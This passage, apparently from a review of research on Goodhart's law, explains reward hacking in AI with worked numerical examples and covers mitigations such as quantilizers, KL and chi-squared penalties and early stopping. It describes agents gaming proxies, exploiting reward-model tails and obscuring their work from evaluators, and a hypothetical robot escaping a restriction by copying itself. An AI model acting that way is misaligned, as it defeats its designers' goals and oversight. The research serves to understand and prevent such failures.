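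*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is not hackable on a set of only two policies, the policy that is optimal for the corrected proxy and a reference policy. This means that if the optimal policy scores higher than the reference on the corrected proxy, it does at least as well as the reference on the true reward. The proof does not cover the intermediate policies during training, or the final policy if training stops short of the optimum.

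### The cost of leaving something out

The resource model that Neth criticises comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, a machine changes the world step by step to raise the value of an incomplete proxy as far as limited resources allow.

If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, as beauty does in Neth's example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true value below a given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level (formally, the set of possible states at or above the level is *compact*). The second is that some missing attribute can fall far enough.

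Conversely, the theorem shows that if the condition fails for some level, a machine can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while true value keeps returning to that level or above. The main reason to expect the condition to hold is diminishing returns, meaning that the more of an attribute people already have, the less they gain by spending further resources on it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation system whose proxy objective is advertising revenue plus engagement quality, omitting content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. The table shows what happens as an optimiser raises the two attributes in the proxy equally and lowers the other two equally.

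| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The breaking point is at a proxy score of 10, but the world does not become worse than it was at the start until the score passes 14, which is 99% of the maximum. Between those scores, the optimiser gradually undoes all the good it did on the way to 10. Designers who watched only the proxy would get no warning, because the proxy score rises throughout.

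The designers can do better under different assumptions. If the machine must keep the missing attributes unchanged, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. However, this may leave little to gain. In the example, the starting state already uses all the resources, so the machine could improve nothing without changing diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect it to be hard to make a machine keep a large set of unlisted things unchanged.

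Designers could instead revise the proxy as the world changes. This does not help if the machine wastes resources, because it might destroy much well-being for a little revenue before anyone could react. Only switching such a machine off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which sacrifices a missing attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. Designers can then guarantee an improvement near the current state by including in the proxy the attributes for which extra resources would do the most good. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, for which extra resources do seven times as much good as for diversity and well-being. Once all four attributes reach 5, extra resources do equal good for each, and the designers should stop.

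Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes the attribute most in need of resources and the one least in need, while the machine leaves the others unchanged. In the example, trading diversity for revenue until both are at 5 raises true value from 16 to 18. Trading well-being for engagement then raises it to the maximum of 20.

For the efficient machine, the theorem requires that the distance it can move the world between two revisions be smaller than the distance over which the current proxy is reliable. The ratio of these distances is a safety factor. To calculate it, designers would have to know how quickly the value of each attribute changes, including the attributes they left out of the proxy. The theorem also requires that the machine not interfere with the revisions.

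### Evaluations that cover only some qualities

In a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, workers neglect the parts of their job that nobody measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI. The agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A share λ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest comes from the designers' real goal, which the agent has partly absorbed.

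Their main proved result is that if λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities, and its work is worse than it could have been. For example, suppose the agent has 100 units of effort to spend on two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one quality and weights it correctly.

| λ | Effort on the evaluated quality | Effort on the other | Loss of true value |
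|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 29% |

The distortion is inevitable in this model, but it may be small. The result fixes its direction and leaves its size open.

Wang and Huang start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny, but their proof also needs a less obvious assumption, that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight at all. If a single overall score happened to equal the designers' true goal, an agent that maximised it would do exactly what they wanted. Wang and Huang argue that a single score cannot avoid the problem, because one number cannot convey a dozen separate qualities, but an optimiser can do without the separate qualities if the score ranks its options correctly.

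The model defines the *distortion index* of a quality as the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight the designers give it. Designers could measure this in advance by calculating how strongly a reward model responds to each quality and asking experts how much each one should matter. For instance, if human raters often prefer a pleasant wrong answer to an unwelcome correct one, the index for pleasing the user will be too high, and the designers can expect flattery. But all unevaluated qualities have the same index, 1 − λ, so designers cannot use it to decide which of them is the most urgent to add. They also cannot calculate it for a quality that nobody has thought of.

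When an agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a calculator, each new tool can interact with all the existing ones, so the number of things to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose one pair of tools in ten interacts in a way that matters, and the designers can run only one check per tool. They then cover at most 69% of what matters with 10 tools, 17% with 100, and 2% with 1,000. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless evaluation effort also grows with the square of the number of tools.

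The paper also claims that reward hacking becomes worse without limit as coverage falls. The proof relies on the main result, which establishes only that some distortion exists, not that it grows. In the square-root example with λ at 0.5 and a large number of equally important qualities, the loss is 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of them and only 0.9% when it covers 2%, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing diverts little effort. The loss could still grow if designers put ever more weight on the few qualities they can check.

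Wang and Huang make two further conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent would gain by spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that just above this level, a more capable agent might be worse for its designers than a less capable one. Both conjectures assume that evaluation becomes less reliable as agents become more capable, which Wang and Huang consider plausible but open to dispute. One step of the argument still lacks a general proof, and the conjectures give no figure for the critical level.

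### Rare but very large errors

The models so far describe what a proxy leaves out. Other results assume nothing about the cause of the error and use only its statistics. In these, the proxy measure M equals the goal G plus an error, and optimisation means discarding every option whose M is below a threshold m, then raising m. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes.

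| Outcome | Correlation between M and G among the remaining options | Expected goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Their definitions differ from those in the earlier work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who call the law weak when the correlation is close to zero and strong when it is negative. The same case can therefore count as strong in one paper and weak in the other.

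In the simplest case, the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let the goal have variance a and the error variance b, and let c be their covariance, which is positive if the error tends to be high where the goal is high. For a large threshold m, the expected goal is about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). If the goal has variance 4, the error has variance 1 and the covariance is zero, the expected goal is about 4/5 of the threshold.

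| Threshold | Share of options above it | Expected goal | Correlation among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4 in a million | 8.4 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 2 in 10¹⁹ | 16.2 | 0.21 |

The correlation disappears, even though the goal keeps rising, because the remaining options all have nearly the same score. Above a threshold of 20, their scores typically differ by a quarter of a point, while the part of the goal that the score doesn't predict still varies by about 0.9 points. The score no longer helps to choose among these options, but they are all far better than the ones it removed. This outcome is benign, so a falling correlation among the top options doesn't prove that optimisation has started to do harm.

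The outcome changes when very large errors are more common. Under a normal distribution, an error more than ten standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 10²³ draws. Such errors are far more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, which uses a *power law*, doubling the size of an error makes it only 5.7 times as rare, whatever its original size.

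They add this error to a goal value spread evenly between 0 and 1. At first, raising the threshold selects good options, and the expected goal value comes close to 1. But no goal value can exceed 1, so an option can only pass a high threshold with a large error, and good options need an error almost as large as bad ones do. At a threshold of 2, the best option is 5.7 times as likely to pass as the worst, and the expected goal value is 0.64. At a threshold of 10, the best option is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, and the expected goal value is 0.52. As the threshold rises further, the expected goal value keeps falling towards 0.5, which is what a random choice would achieve.

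An *exponential* error lies between these cases. Each rise in the threshold then removes the same proportion of good and bad options, so the expected goal levels off. If the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, it levels off at about 0.999. For another family of errors, numerical calculations suggest that the expected goal may rise, fall and rise again, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that these calculations may be unreliable.

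El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective designers can safely be when errors follow a power law, based on the correlation between the proxy and the goal before any selection. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The correlation before selection does not determine the safety margin, because the same correlation can allow far more selection if the errors are distributed differently. If both the goal and the error follow normal distributions, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for a correlation of 0.99 puts the limit at roughly one option in 50 billion, and the goal keeps rising even beyond that point. The limit can also be much looser when both follow power laws. In one example where the error has the heavier tail,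 the harm begins only at about one option in four million, whereas the rule of thumb would have set the limit at one in 256.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Apart from the covariance term in the normal case, these results assume the error is independent of the goal. In practice, a proxy's errors may be largest on the worst options. A plan to deceive inspectors, for instance, is both bad and likely to score too high.

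When the goal and the error are normally distributed, dependence between them makes little difference as long as the goal varies more than the error. With the earlier variances of 4 and 1, a covariance of 1 reduces the growth factor from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. But the growth factor in Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula can be negative if the error varies more than the goal, so light tails alone do not make optimisation safe. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the expected goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point added to the threshold.

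With heavy tails, dependence between the goal and the error can make a search harmful rather than just useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where the goal cannot go below zero and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for large errors, and so for options that are nearly worthless. At a threshold of 100, the expected goal is about 0.0001 in one version of the example and about 0.000001 in a version with a somewhat lighter tail. The lighter tail does more harm because, in this construction, an option must have an even lower goal before an error of that size becomes likely. The goal falls to its minimum in this example, whereas it fell back only to its average in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, which had no dependence.

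If the goal has no minimum, optimizing an objective that measures it with error can lower the goal without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for an example where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common among worse options. Knowing the error's exact average and variance at every level would therefore not reveal the danger to designers.

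El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm suggests how such errors might arise. The algorithm's suggestions gradually change what the user wants, and the designers' test underestimates how strongly the user gets hooked. Across a wide range of possible algorithms, the test results have a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Yet among 100,000 algorithms, the one that scores highest on the test has a true value of 986, while the highest true value is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates why a test on fixed data can miss effects that appear only after release.

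### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI must limit optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where it becomes harmful. Their argument builds on the results on tails. Whether optimisation does harm depends on the tail of the error, which is the difference between the proxy and the true goal, and nobody can know that tail because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They add that human preferences are so complex that the error can grow in many directions, which makes the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default.

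Part of this argument is sound. Designers who know only a proxy's scores and its average accuracy cannot work out its breaking point, because objectives that agree on every option anyone has checked can break at very different pressures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, in which the harm has no limit, shows that designers cannot work it out even if they also know the variance of the error.

A goal can be measurable even if nobody can write a formula for it. Employees, for example, can tell whether their pay is right even if they could not write the payroll program. Designers can estimate a proxy's error by asking people to judge a sample of options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also measured the tails of reward models' scores and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Such measurements still leave open how large the error is for options much rarer than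 any in the sample, unless the designers know enough about the proxy to rule out large errors there.

Designers can set a safety margin without knowing the exact breaking point, as long as they know a level of pressure that is safe. The 2e bound gives them one if they can establish a small uniform error, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result gives them one for short steps between revisions. Designers of a general-purpose system may not have the information these results require, but that does not mean nobody could ever have it.

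The claim about the default outcome also goes beyond the theorems. Maier and colleagues say that the strong form can be avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with an exponential error contradicts this. The goal cannot exceed 1, so it has no tail and the error does, yet the expected goal never falls from its plateau. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody knows which families real objectives belong to, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

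One limit that Maier and colleagues suggest is stopping training early to leave a safety margin. If their argument were right, developers could not know whether they had stopped early enough.

### Models that are simple enough to solve

Kovarik and colleagues raise the deeper question of whether theorems about such simple models can settle anything about the worst outcomes. They compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket. If someone predicts that the rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still cannot test the prediction. A model must include whatever the argument depends on, though it can be inaccurate in other respects.

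They apply the same test to an argument that extreme optimisation of almost any goal would lead to human extinction. One step in the argument is that a powerful agent could get round any restriction. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade someone outside to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, or damage its own cameras so that it could no longer see the chalk. A model can test that step only if it allows at least one strategy of this sort.

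The models in these theorems don't have such strategies. The results about tails include only options, each with a goal and an error attached, and no model of a world. The resource model represents everything people value as a ready-made list of attributes. Anyone with the whole list could solve the problem by telling the machine to raise whichever attribute is lowest. In the recommendation example, that leads to the best state, with all four attributes at 5. The theorem assumes that designers cannot use the full list, so it cannot show how hard it would be to write one.

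Adding the missing features would make the models harder to solve, and any model rich enough to test the argument may be too complex for proofs. If so, the lack of a proof that extreme optimisation is catastrophic is only weak evidence that it is safe. A proof that it is safe in a simple model would be equally weak evidence.

This objection is weaker for smaller harms. A theorem about flattery or advertising revenue can be informative even if its model leaves out robots that copy themselves. Models too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Kovarik and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the question of extinction could be split into parts that simpler models could handle one at a time.

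## Mathematical results on limiting the optimiser

An objective that is accurate only on familiar options can still be safe if the optimiser stays among those options. Designers could tolerate some flaws in the objective if they restrict how far the system may move from behaviour they already trust. Several results give guarantees for systems restricted in this way, but each requires some prior knowledge and sacrifices some performance.

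### Picking at random from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by their score on the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

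Every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the others become impossible. Expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what the base distribution would cause. In general, for the top fraction q, the limit is 1/q times. To calculate this limit, designers only need to know how much harm the base distribution does on average, without subtracting any benefits. They don't need to know which actions are harmful or why the proxy overrates them.

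In the earlier example of a thousand plans, the base distribution is a random choice among them, and the one flawed plan scores highest.

| Share of plans kept | Chance of picking the flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 49.85 |
| 10% | 1% | 93.14 |
| 6.3% | 1.6% | 93.82 |
| 1% | 10% | 79.64 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −100.00 |

The risk reaches the 1/q limit in every row, because a flawed plan with the highest score is the worst case. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% still does better than an optimiser that takes the best of ten random plans. Both have a 1% chance of picking the flawed plan, but the average true value is 93.14 for the quantilizer and 89.08 for the optimiser. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. If 1/q is 100, a strategy that made any action more than 100 times as likely would break the limit if all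 the harm came from that action. The best strategy within the limit therefore makes the highest-scoring actions 100 times as likely.

A quantilizer may also avoid a weakness of systems that accept any result above a set standard. Such a system might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would easily meet the standard. If the people whose actions make up the base distribution almost never build maximisers, a quantilizer will rarely build one either.

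The guarantee weakens as decisions accumulate. Suppose one in a million decisions drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster. With q at 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per decision, or 1% over 100 decisions. After 10,000 decisions the upper limit on the risk reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees any safety.

Even this calculation assumes the base rate stays at one in a million in whatever situations the quantilizer creates. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each. The person would cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately could raise the chance of each to one in ten, and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would restore the limit of 100 times the base rate, or one in ten million, but leave much less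 room to improve each step. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers of language models already use a softer restriction in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. From the score they subtract a penalty proportional to the language model's *KL divergence* from its starting version. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives and measured in *nats*. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 makes every answer it can give 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

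Because KL divergence is an average, a model can make a few answers vastly more likely while barely increasing the divergence, as long as it still gives them rarely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can exploit this to achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

The construction picks a very high reward t and makes answers that score above t more common, so that their total probability is c/t for some constant c. This raises the average reward by at least about c. As t grows, the increase stays roughly the same, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The table gives an example with c = 10, where rewards start at 1 and the chance of a reward above t is originally 1/t³. For comparison, the last column shows the largest increase possible with the same KL divergence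 if rewards followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

| Reward t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the new model behaves like the old one 99,999 times in 100,000, and the remaining answer gets an enormous reward. If true utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, so almost all of the rise in reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although their definition requires only that the result be no better than the starting model, not that it be worse.

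The penalty works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Since the reward is utility plus error, this factor is the product of one factor for utility and one for error, so selecting for error doesn't interfere with selecting for utility when the two are independent. If utility has no maximum, it rises without limit as designers weaken the penalty. This requires the error's tail to fall faster than exponentially, because with an exponential error there is no best policy once the penalty is weak enough. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast between heavy and light tails when an optimiser discards every option below a threshold.

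Even with heavy tails, training may not find the policies in the proof, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL divergence and reward would both keep growing, which could allow utility to grow too. They are more worried about developers holding KL divergence fixed. In their simple model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the reward is high, making the exploits more extreme and letting quality fall increases it further with the least added KL divergence.

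Designers could block the loophole by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce its own error. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the Llama 7B chat model. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly like a bell curve. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous because one plot contained an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

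Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an automated attack to search for text that Starling would overrate. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, but the chance that Llama would write it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise average reward by only about 0.026. (The sum printed in the paper comes to 0.019, but 0.026 is correct if Llama's average reward was −0.33 instead of 0.33.) With the same divergence, a quantilizer could pick from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, those answers would average almost five standard deviations above the mean.

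This is evidence against the loophole in Starling, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger search might find one with a much higher score. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

A more serious problem is that the reassuring theorem requires the error to be independent of utility, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems to be false in practice. Other researchers had already seen true performance fall as they optimised small reward models, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors have features that people dislike.

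Critics in online forums object more generally that errors an optimiser seeks out, as in the plan to deceive inspectors, don't behave like independent noise.

Light tails are not enough even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options with utility between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. As the threshold for selection rises, mediocre options with large errors make up more of those that pass, and average utility falls back to 0. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

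### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Another approach is to let the system follow the proxy and stop it before the true reward can decrease. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. As before, reward functions are arrows. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its action frequencies, and the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, like a room.

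A system that raises its proxy reward as quickly as possible first moves straight in the proxy reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the system reaches a boundary and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose the proxy's arrow points due north and the true reward's arrow points 40° west of north. If the system slides along a wall that runs 45° east of north, its path is 85° from the true reward's arrow, so the true reward still rises slightly. If the wall runs 60° east of north, the angle is 100° and the true reward falls.

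Designers don't know which way the true arrow points, but if they know it is within 40° of the proxy's arrow, they can safely let the system move in any direction within 50° of the proxy's arrow. They can recognise these directions by how quickly the proxy reward rises per unit of distance. At 50°, it rises at 64% of its maximum rate, which is the rate straight along the proxy's arrow. The general rule is to stop when the rate falls below sin θ times the maximum, where θ is the largest possible angle between the two arrows. This limit is 9% of the maximum when θ is 5°, 34% when it is 20° and 87% when it is 60°.

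The rate can only fall as the system meets more walls, so harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues. It also means the rule picks the point on the training path with the best worst case. Karwowski and colleagues give a formula for finding the best worst case among all policies, not just those on the path. It takes the part of a policy's coordinates that lies along the proxy's arrow and subtracts tan θ times the part at right angles to it. For an angle of 40°, each unit at right angles to the arrow cancels 0.84 units along it.

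In tests on small artificial environments such as grids and random decision problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without the stopping rule. The rule prevented the fall every time, but reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. It is pessimistic because it stops optimisation as soon as the reward would fall under any reward function within the angle, even if it would still rise under most of the others.

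They also prove a limit on the *regret*, which is how far the final policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. If both arrows have length one, the regret is at most the diameter of the room minus cos θ times the distance the system has moved. This is easiest to see when the system stops at the first wall, because each unit of distance has then raised the true reward by cos θ. If the diameter is 10 and θ is 20°, the regret is at most 4.4 after the system has moved 6 units, and at most 9.1 after it has moved 1 unit. An accurate proxy therefore guarantees little if the system has to stop soon after it starts.

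If the bound on the angle is too small, the rule may permit as much harm as ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data used to build the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The method also requires knowing how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which designers of large systems can only approximate.

### A proxy that is accurate where people already go

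*Correlated Proxies* replaces the angle with a correlation that designers can estimate from familiar behaviour. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r over the situations that a chosen *base policy* visits and the actions it takes there. Elsewhere, the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount. Reward hacking means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

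One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway speed up while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

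The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves on the base policy. It uses the *chi-squared (χ²) divergence*, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each situation and action, calculate how many times more often the new policy visits it, then average this figure over the new policy's visits and subtract one. If the proxy reward has risen by g, the true reward has risen by at least

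(g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, and any proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees some improvement. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure drops to 0.44. This comes close to a measurable safety margin, because designers can calculate the bound without knowing the true reward outside the base policy's behaviour.

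The guarantee does not apply if the new policy visits anything that the base policy never visits. Even when it applies, the bound might never rise above zero, in which case it does not guarantee any improvement.

The theorem suggests two changes to the usual KL penalty. The first is to replace KL with χ², which counts large increases in probability much more heavily. Suppose a policy takes some action 1% of the time and the base policy takes it once in a million times. The action adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence, but about 100 to the χ² divergence. Using χ² also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found, as long as the reward has finite variance. In the example with heavy tails, raising the average reward by 15 points requires a χ² divergence of at least 300.

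The second change is to compare the situations that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose in each one. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks very similar to it judging by its actions alone, but over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for systems that take many steps.

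Experiments in five environments gave the following true rewards, where higher is better. Each figure for a penalty uses the best strength tested.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
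| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did serious harm in every environment. The χ² penalty prevented this, and in the traffic and glucose environments it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In pandemic control it achieved only 11%. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which designers usually can't do. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that an optimiser could exploit that model too.

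### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a given policy, they can calculate this worst reward exactly, which leads to a new lower bound on the true gain:

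r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² removes the part of the policy's movement that the gain in proxy reward accounts for. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.25 to 0.28. With a proxy gain of 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. However, both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, 0.6 in this example, so the new bound guarantees a larger improvement only in cases where the old bound already guaranteed some improvement.

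In most tests, the new method gave better worst-case results than the earlier χ² method and stayed competitive on the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking in the traffic example. It also shows designers which weights would do the most damage, and so where their proxy is vulnerable. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

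Designers still have to choose the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the ones with the best worst-case results, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Too high a value excludes some possible true rewards from the worst case, while too low a value makes the policy overcautious.

Situations that the base policy never visits cause another difficulty. The correlation does not limit the reward there, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. In theory, this should keep the trained policy away from them. But a neural network has to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is, and when developers trained that network too little, policies still entered unvisited situations. More training greatly reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network detected no unvisited situations, but Liu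 and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

### When the base policy is unsafe or too weak

The guarantees for quantilizers, KL penalties and both χ² methods are relative to a base policy that designers trust. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 100 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be up to 100 times as likely to cause one, so the bound allows a disaster at every decision. The χ² bounds only compare a new policy with the base policy, so they can certify a new policy as an improvement when it is still unacceptable.

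Designers may also misjudge the base policy. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward in ordinary situations, where both have a standard deviation of 1. One visit in a million leads to a disaster with a true reward of −1,000,000, which the proxy scores as average. A sample of 10,000 visits would miss the disaster 99% of the time, and the designers would estimate a correlation of 0.9. The real correlation is about 0.0009, because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variation in the true reward, so a χ² bound based on the estimate would be worthless.

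Human behaviour is an obvious choice for the base policy, but it limits what the system can achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about using language models as the base distribution, points out that a system that acts like a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If one human attempt in a trillion would solve such a problem, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would solve it at most once in ten billion attempts. Reducing q far enough to make success likely would raise the limit on expected harm to about a trillion times the base policy's expected harm.

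A quantilizer is therefore most useful when good solutions are much more common than disasters in the base distribution, as in the search where acceptable worlds far outnumbered siren worlds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and one in a billion is disastrous, setting q to 0.001 could make success almost certain while keeping the risk of disaster to at most one in a million.

The forum post suggests improving the base distribution by asking a language model to imitate an unusually capable person. That could bring the system up to the best human performance, but the designers would then need to know how often the imitated person causes harm, which they could not learn from records of ordinary people's behaviour.

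## Experiments that optimise imperfect reward models

Researchers who deliberately over-optimise an objective need to measure the true goal at every level of optimisation pressure, but human judgements are too expensive to collect in such numbers. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model in place of people. They treat its score as the truth and use smaller reward models, trained on its judgements, as proxies. Researchers can then record both scores while an optimiser pushes up the proxy's.

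### Two curves with a peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their *gold* model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels.

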